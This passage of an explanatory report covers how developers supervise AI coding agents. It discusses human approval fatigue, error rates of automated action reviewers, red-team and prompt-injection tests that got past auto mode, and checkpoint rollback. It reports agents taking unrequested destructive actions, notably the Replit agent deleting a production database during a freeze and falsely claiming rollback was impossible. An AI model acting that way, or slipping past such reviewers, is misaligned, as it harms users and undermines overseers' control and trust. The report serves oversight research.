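The main counterargument is that developers can make switching between agents easier or less frequent. In a Hacker News discussion that fny started after finding two or three agents exhausting, another developer suggested having each agent ask its questions together at the start, in plan mode. Martinelli wants most decisions written into a specification before any agent begins, with a list of open questions for people to answer. The developer still has to make the decisions, but can make them in one sitting while the subject is fresh. Martinelli teaches this method for a living, and his post doesn't include any measurements of how well it works.

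Written reminders help with the remaining task switches. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume their work. Leroy recommends making a short "ready-to-resume" plan before switching tasks. Snijder's names and colors partly serve the same purpose, and he says they cut the time to find the right session from half a minute to a second.

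Developers can also stop checking agents that don't need them. A writer at the software company Mergify decided in March that two agents was the safe number, but he now usually has at least ten sessions open. The agents need help less often, and a single screen shows which ones are waiting. Because independent tasks rarely finish together, more than two agents almost never need him within the same five minutes. This is a good argument against limiting the number of sessions, but it depends on the status display being accurate. Hapuarachchi and Edwards found that their own display still showed "working" after an agent had finished.

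Kuhne's solution is a decision queue. Each task is a text file in git beside the code. An agent researches new tasks, builds the ones he has marked as safe, and tests the results, but it can't deploy to production. A script collects everything that needs his judgment into one prioritized list, with a page for each task explaining what the agent built and why. He takes one item, reads its page, records a decision and puts the item back in the queue before opening another. He no longer has to remember the other tasks, because the files hold their state.

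Kuhne says he no longer feels lost or distracted, but the work is "still exhausting". That seems plausible, since a queue makes each decision easier to pick up but doesn't reduce the number of decisions. He also has to keep tasks from stalling while they wait for him, and to prepare explanations that let him get into a task in one minute instead of twenty.

None of these writers compared their habits with a simple limit on the number of agents, and I know of no experiment that has. Hapuarachchi and Edwards plan a related test in which people leave several small projects and return after a short break and again the next day. A return will count as successful only if the person can state the original goal, explain what changed and give a sensible next instruction.

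Until somebody has results, Snijder's reason for a fixed limit is worth taking seriously. Starting another agent feels like progress, but about an hour later the developer feels vaguely lost. He made a limit of two agents a rule rather than a guideline because he expected to find a good excuse for every exception.

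## Do people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, about six in seven approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The test differed from ordinary work in several ways, so that share may not apply to developers working on code they care about. But researchers have long found similar lapses among people responding to security warnings or searching for rare objects, including people whose job is to be careful.

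### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. It takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

Researchers can't tell from an approval rate alone whether people notice dangerous actions. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. At a 97% approval rate, users reject 30 prompts in every 1,000, but those 30 might not include the dangerous one. Developers also reject harmless commands, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task. To measure whether people notice danger, researchers have to know which prompts were dangerous, and ordinary usage records don't label them.

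Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything Claude Code asks them to, but most reasons for rejecting a plan have nothing to do with danger.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic avoided the labeling problem by inserting dangerous commands itself. It hired testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave these commands to its automated reviewer.

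The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of them caught the command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also suggests that people who approve prompts as these testers did would add almost nothing as a second check behind an automated reviewer. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone, though a more attentive person would add more than that. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it allowed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

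Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't be the main reason testers missed the commands, because about five in six approved the command even when it came early.

The decline itself is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for each planted command at random.

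### How well the result applies to real work

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing real to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete their company's database has a much stronger reason to stop. Approving a destructive command may even be sensible in a test environment, since somebody can rebuild it. Developers at work may therefore catch more than 13.6%.

Other features of the test could instead have made people more likely to notice danger than they would be in ordinary work. People often take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many of the harmful actions in Anthropic's incident log looked like ordinary problem-solving.

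Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. That matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. The automated reviewer blocked few harmless actions in Anthropic's other tests, but a fair comparison would measure both missed dangerous commands and blocked harmless ones on the same prompts.

Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and its post doesn't list the commands. These weaknesses probably don't explain all of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, because it is so wide, but 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate of how often working developers catch dangerous commands. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through.

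An independent experiment produced a much higher figure under easier conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them.

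The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions, and the assistant still completed 94% of the necessary ones. They were therefore telling the two kinds apart, and each prompt took them about eight seconds.

These prompts were easier to judge than shell commands because each described the action in plain language, there were only 18, and more than a third were for something the user hadn't requested. The actions were also less harmful than Anthropic's, so some people may have noticed that they hadn't requested an action but approved it because they liked the idea. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were traveling.

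In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for people to review. This saved people some work but didn't make them stricter. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the first group, even though most of the prompts they saw were now worth refusing.

### Repeated warnings

Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it many times. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain that the brain builds a model of a warning when a person first sees it. When a later warning looks similar, the person relies on that model and, without deciding to, pays less attention to what is on the screen.

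The researchers tested this on 102 students over three working weeks. Each day, the students had to install three apps on their own phones and rank them. The apps came from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app wanted to do. The students had to refuse any app that asked to do one of four things, such as delete their photos or charge their credit card. They passed a quiz on the rule beforehand, and the instructions said that they could lose course credit if they broke it too often.

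The students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing color, symbol or animation. A day or more without warnings partly restored their attention.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of them were for risky apps. A developer using manual approval can see far more prompts than that in an hour, nearly all of them for harmless actions and in the same format. Developers should become habituated at least as strongly, although those with production access have more at stake than the students did. The results also suggest that making risky prompts look different from routine ones and showing fewer prompts overall would each help somewhat.

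Vance and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments, including one similar to Anthropic's in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same message repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a later experiment, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

Many people never read such messages. *Android Permissions* (Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others, and in both studies 17% of people paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Anthropic's testers may have learned to click through such messages years before, which could help explain why so many of them missed the command even early in a session.

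Some evidence suggests a similar change among developers reviewing agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

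Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they couldn't measure code quality. If the agents improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less. Reading a pull request is also a different task from answering a permission prompt.

### Rare dangers

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Psychologists study this by asking people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

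Most of this change occurs because people require more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies consistently find searchers become more reluctant to say that a target is present, while their ability to distinguish targets from other objects changes little.

An invented example shows how this could happen with permission prompts. Suppose a developer gives every command a mental danger score. Harmless commands average 0 and dangerous ones 2.5, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The developer rejects any command above a threshold:

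| Threshold | Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 31% | 2% |

The developer is equally good at judging commands in both rows. But if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer using the lower threshold has to reject about 106 harmless commands to have a good chance of catching the dangerous one. Most developers would find this intolerable and raise the threshold so they could get work done, which means they would miss some dangerous commands.

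Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they learned after each image whether they had been right. Developers get a rough version of this feedback, because nearly every command they approve turns out to be harmless. Nobody seems to have tested whether it has the same effect on how they respond to permission prompts.

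*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that even trained searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, miss rare targets, and that the effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). That remedy mixed in short bursts of images with many targets and told people how they had done, but it also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

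A company could try something similar by occasionally showing developers fake dangerous prompts and telling them when they approve one. But this would add interruptions to a system that already has too many, and the benefit might not last.

In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The numbers are small, but a visible failure seems to make people more alert only briefly.

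### Prompts that don't show the danger

Sometimes even a careful person can't tell from the prompt that a command is dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever is in that script.

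The study shows that paying closer attention to the prompt wouldn't be enough, because the developer would have to open the script before answering. Few people would do that for every prompt. The study started from cases where something had gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often uninformative prompts lead to damage.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these decisions. The practitioners weigh an action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent, and where it is running. They understand the agent mostly from what they can see and review, and are less sure what it does out of view. Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers to show more clearly what an action would affect and whether the user could undo it. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.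 A developer who keeps approving the same kind of command may trust it or may just be tired of being asked.

### What 203 developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey published in November 2026, asked developers how closely they look at what they approve. The researchers recruited current users of coding agents in August and September through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents could receive $6.

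The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplicates and failed attention checks, another 251 from the social media group that were completed in under 13 minutes, and seven more after manual review. The screening probably improved the data, but it may also have removed some honest people who answer quickly. About 64% of the remaining respondents lived in the United States, half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code.

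The survey listed seven types of action and asked how often respondents approved each without close review. 64% said they often did this for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully weren't clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. But respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line changes to files, were less likely to skip close review for four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

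Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other respondents. The odds were still about 2.8 times as high in the group that knew of an incident or worrying practice after the researchers adjusted for how people were recruited and how often and how long they had used agents. Adjusting for use matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts. The result doesn't show that learning about an incident makes people careless, since developers who let agents do riskier work, for example, might see more go wrong and also have more prompts to get through.

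Respondents also rated how much independence they give agents in each of 11 activities. Testing received a high rating from 53% of them and planning from 34%, but differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The rest could reflect developers treating particular activities differently, or errors in the ratings. So a developer's general habits seem to matter more than the kind of work, although the risk of a task would be a better reason to change the settings than the developer's temperament.

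Respondents who gave agents more independence also tended to approve actions without close review more often. This was true in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type. Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a record of what their agents had done.

When respondents stepped in, they usually did so because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed too much (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Developers may see few such commands or fail to notice them, and their answers don't show which.

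63% of respondents found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding code they hadn't written, tracking changes across files and sessions, and not knowing whether the output was correct. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were slightly more likely to say they did this.

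These figures are self-reported, and the survey can't show what causes what because each person answered only once. The phrase "without close review" covers both glancing at a familiar test command, which may be reasonable, and approving a deletion unread. The researchers didn't ask about allow-rules, so they don't know which actions triggered a prompt for each person.

People may also be poor judges of their own attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants failed to fix 43 of 71 hidden faults, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. The developers in the survey who call themselves careful reviewers could be similarly overconfident.

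An open question asked what would make respondents give agents more autonomy. The researchers sorted 175 answers into four overlapping groups:

| What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable agents that do the work correctly and check it | 66% |
| Observable agents that show what they are doing and why | 35% |
| Bounded agents with adjustable permissions and safeguards | 34% |
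| Reversible actions, so that mistakes do limited damage | 19% |

Fifty-nine percent of the answers mentioned at least one of the last three. The researchers suggest that a prompt should preview which files and resources an action would change, much as a diff does for code. This would help with commands like `python3 setup.py`, where the text reveals almost nothing. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that a preview might make developers more confident without improving their decisions.

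## How often is an automated reviewer wrong?

In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked about one in 250 harmless actions and allowed about one in six dangerous ones. Later tests counted failures in different ways and found failure rates from zero to 81%. Much of that spread comes from the test cases, some of which contain deliberate attacks and others ordinary requests that an agent could easily take too far.

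### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the reviewer, which used Sonnet 4.6 at the time, on three sets of actions. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows.

| Test set | Actions | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real actions | 10,000 | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
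| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions where an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set is small because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and label it.

The 17% miss rate represents nine of 52 overreaching actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples), so the reviewer might miss as few as one overreaching action in eleven or as many as nearly one in three. For the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the interval is much narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%. The fast filter's 6.6% miss rate can't be a simple count, since three misses out of 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average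 over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

These intervals account only for chance. The set of overreaching actions includes only those that someone noticed, and the unnoticed ones may also be harder for a model to catch. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast filter and to decide what the reviewer should read, and systems usually do better on cases that helped shape them than on new ones. Anthropic's August post gives no updated figure for this set, although the default reviewer is now Sonnet 5.

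### Why most blocks are false alarms

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 agent actions are dangerous. At the March error rates, the reviewer would block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. It would also block about eight of the dangerous ones and miss about two. About 40 of its 48 blocks would therefore be false alarms.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False blocks | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
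|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 98% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 83% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 32% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in all three rows. False alarms outnumber real ones when dangerous actions are rare, because even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms over thousands of harmless actions.

Anthropic says a false block usually leads to only a single retry. Catching eight dangerous actions in 10,000 is well worth forty retries. False blocks would be a serious problem if every block interrupted the developer, who would see about five false alarms for each real danger and might start approving blocked actions by reflex. The fast filter alone would catch about one more dangerous action, but it would also block about 800 more harmless ones.

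Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the reviewer's refusals. When it can't find one during an overnight run, that part of the job may have to wait until morning.

The same arithmetic could explain why about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so Gusto could have seen that figure even if no action was dangerous. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the blocks he encountered were justified, but he is only one user, and he said they were rare.

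### Seeing the danger and misreading consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer misjudged whether the user had consented to the action, rather than how dangerous it was. For example, it might have treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one.

The March figures suggest that many of these mistakes happen in the slower second stage. The fast filter missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions, so it had probably flagged five or six of the nine final misses, which the second stage then released. The second stage's careful reasoning removes most false blocks, but it can also lead the model to mistake something in the conversation for permission.

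*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auto mode handles unclear permission. The researchers wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A fixed rule determined which items the user meant, and the researchers placed similar items beside them that the agent had to leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something.

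| | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. In this test, some of those files stood in for outside systems, so an agent could "delete" a stored object by editing a list. Most real projects don't work like that, so the 70.3% is a better measure of the reviewer's judgment.

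Ji and colleagues say neither miss rate is directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put the right and wrong targets close together. They also ran each request only once, in April, and had another AI model judge the actions. A person who checked 50 of that model's judgments agreed with 44.

Anthropic uses branch deletion as an example of what auto mode should block, but the reviewer allowed 17 of 22 unauthorized actions in the branch tasks. It tended to flag commands that deleted many branches at once and allow those that deleted one wrong branch. It has no information about who owns a branch, so it may be relying on how many branches a command deletes. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% in bypass mode.

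An automated reviewer seems to allow an action when the user has clearly asked for it. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much access different agent defenses leave open, reports that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction was in the user's message. This largely follows from Anthropic's rules, which let users authorize most risky actions, but it means a developer who asks for something harmful by mistake can't count on the reviewer to block it.

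### Harm that the command doesn't show

*Shall We Approve?* measured how often auto mode misses hidden harm. In each of 102 harmful tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command but a safe version of the tool.

With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked the command in 3.9% of the matching harmless tasks. When the researchers replaced the reviewer with their own system, which tries each command in a sandbox first, harm fell to 6.9% and false blocks to 2.0%.

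Those error rates come from a modified version of auto mode, not the product Anthropic sells. The researchers kept its rules and two stages but used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. They were also comparing auto mode with a system of their own. The more general result is that a stricter reviewer wouldn't solve the problem. When their approver saw the conversation but no report of the command's effects, it allowed less harm than auto mode but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. It couldn't distinguish the two versions of a tool, so it could reduce misses only by blocking more of both.

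### OpenAI's own figures

Trębacz and colleagues published results for Codex's Auto-review in April 2026, when it used GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. They give the share of correct decisions, which this table turns into error rates:

| Test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% blocked |
| Synthetic overreach | 9.7% missed |
| Synthetic prompt injection: running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% missed |
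| Synthetic prompt injection, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 9.8% missed |
| MonitoringBench (Hard), a set of harmful agent runs | 3.9% missed |

The 0.9% figure is based on the assumption that the user's approval was correct. People approve some dangerous commands, so a few of those blocks may have been right. The prompt-injection results depend heavily on which categories are counted. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed most of the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. MonitoringBench's scoring is generous because the reviewer gets credit for rejecting any action in a harmful run, even if it allows the most damaging one.

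OpenAI gives no sample sizes, so nobody outside the company can calculate confidence intervals for these figures. The figures also can't be used to rank Codex against Claude Code, because harm inside the sandbox doesn't count as a miss. OpenAI notes that Auto-review checks only requests to cross a boundary.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

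Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested reached that level or higher in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is useful because the harm was real, but these percentages don't give the risk of an ordinary session because Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions it flagged under each setting. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the published rates would mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. If it flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would look much better.

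Developers also chose their own settings. The Gusto engineer who praised auto mode's blocks switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, and checks each command himself. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more work that could damage a production system. Auto mode sessions may run longer, though, and give the agent more chances to cause harm, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. Readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the reviewer without the number of sessions, the flagging rates and some information about the tasks.

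### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then repeated the test and included attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

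On the unseen attacks, the stronger reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic having seen the attacks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

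All of these rates come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes methods and lessons but gives no results, and neither company says who paid for the work or which version of Claude Code was tested. Apollo also invites other companies to commission similar work. One of its lessons is that reviewers need a way to get a user's informed consent during tasks that run for hours or days, without constantly interrupting the user.

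### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one 10 times, in Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent | With automated reviewer | Without reviewer |
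|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but almost none succeeded in bypass mode either. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so the test provides little evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer catches an agent that an attacker has taken over. The test is more informative about Codex, where Auto-review mode cut successful attacks by about two-thirds compared with Full Access, though some of that reduction may come from the sandbox.

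The 720 attempts also aren't independent, because a model that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore it the next nine times. Testing how the model copes with different attacks requires new scenarios, since repeating one only shows how consistently the model responds to it.

If an attack never succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 720 trials, that limit is about 0.4%. If all 10 runs of a scenario always had the same result, they would count as only 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4.2%. The actual limit is probably between these two. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of trials is 720 / (1 + 9*r*). A correlation of 0.5 gives about 131 trials and a limit of 2.3%. Ji and colleagues dealt with the same problem by grouping actions from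 the same request when they calculated their confidence intervals.

Codex's 5.83% is equally hard to interpret. It represents 42 successes, which could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42, and Anthropic doesn't give results for each scenario. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

A few weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got harmful code past auto mode while Claude Code was running Opus 5. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that Rehberger put the success rate at 80%, and that in a few cases auto mode stopped the agent from shutting the harmful code down. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives a range of 60% to 80% and notes that the main version of the attack worked in three of only five runs. That result is consistent with a true rate of about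 23% to 88%. But even one success shows that a new kind of attack can work when 72 others have failed, so Crosley would rely on operating-system isolation and limits on outgoing network connections instead.

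## Which of an agent's mistakes can be undone?

Neither people nor automated reviewers catch every dangerous action, so the damage also depends on what the developer can undo. Reversing an edit to a source file usually takes seconds. Recovering a deleted database can take days, and the developer can't remove a sent email from the recipient's inbox.

A coding tool's checkpoints can restore recent copies of files the agent edited, and git can restore whatever somebody has committed. Database backups can restore the records that a running program stores, such as customers and orders, which git doesn't track. None of these can undo effects that have already left the developer's systems, such as messages, payments and leaked passwords. The developer can only try to repair the damage by apologizing, asking for the money back or replacing the password.

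### What a checkpoint saves

Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the developer sends a prompt. When the agent changes a file with its editing tools, Claude Code keeps a copy of the earlier version. The developer can type `/rewind`, pick one of their prompts, and restore the files, the conversation or both to that point. Claude Code keeps the copies for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

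Shell commands are the main gap in what a rewind can undo. Anthropic warns that if the agent rewrites a file with `sed -i` or deletes it with `rm`, a rewind won't restore the old version unless an editing tool had already changed that file in the main conversation. A rewind also leaves most subagents' edits in place and skips files that the project reaches through links.

This gap matters most to developers who let file edits run automatically, because Claude Code can then delete project files without asking, and a rewind may not restore them.

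Cursor creates a checkpoint for every prompt that leads the agent to change code, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3*. Checkpoints are stored on the developer's computer, separately from git, and track the agent's changes but not the developer's own. In an older forum report, *Lost dozens of files*, an agent had moved a project's code with a command. When the user restored a checkpoint, Cursor deleted the moved files without restoring them to their original location.

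Hermes Agent covers more commands. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, it takes a snapshot before edits and before common destructive commands, including `rm`, `mv` and `git reset`. It takes at most one snapshot per folder in each turn and stores it in a separate, hidden git repository. But the feature is off by default because most users never roll back and the snapshots take up space. Hermes also skips files larger than 10 MB unless the user raises the limit.

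Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy work. In Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, returning to an earlier checkpoint erases any edits a developer has made by hand to a file after the agent changed it, according to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*. Hermes normally leaves these hand-edited files alone and lists them.

Some setups that developers use for unattended runs also lack checkpoints. Hermes takes none when its commands run in a container, and Cursor has no restore button for cloud agents, according to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*. Developers who isolate their agents this way have to rely on git.

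### One run with four kinds of change

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let a web shop's customers store several phone numbers, then goes to lunch. The agent does four things:

1. It edits four source files with its editing tools.
2. It deletes `prices.csv` with `rm`. The developer had spent three days filling in this file and had never committed it.
3. It runs a migration, a script that changes a database's structure, and removes the old phone-number column from the live database.
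4. It emails 300 customers to ask them to check their numbers.

The developer had committed the source code that morning, and the database has a nightly backup.

| Change | Claude Code rewind | Hermes rollback, if switched on | Morning's git commit | Nightly database backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited source files | Recovers them | Recovers them | Recovers them | No help |
| Deleted `prices.csv` | No help | Recovers it, if it is under the size limit | No help | No help |
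| Removed database column | Removes the script, but the column stays deleted | Removes the script, but the column stays deleted | Removes the script, but the column stays deleted | Recovers the numbers as they were last night |
| Sent emails | No help | No help | No help | No help |

The third row is the easiest to misjudge. After a rewind, the project looks as it did before lunch, but its code uses a column that the database no longer has. Running the migration in reverse would recreate the column but leave it empty, because the phone numbers are only in the backup.

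Restoring last night's backup would bring back the phone numbers, but it would also erase every order placed since then. The developer would do better to restore the backup to a separate database and copy the phone numbers across, though any numbers customers added that morning would still be missing. Some hosts offer point-in-time restore, which can recover those too by rebuilding the database as it was just before the migration.

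### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and destroyed months of work in seconds.

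The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, according to a post of his quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He tried the rollback and it worked. The "months of work" claim was also doubtful, since Lemkin had been using Replit for only about a week. Neither report suggests that the agent had tested the rollback before ruling it out.

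Most of these details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollbacks and building a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but would have led him to challenge what the agent told him about it.

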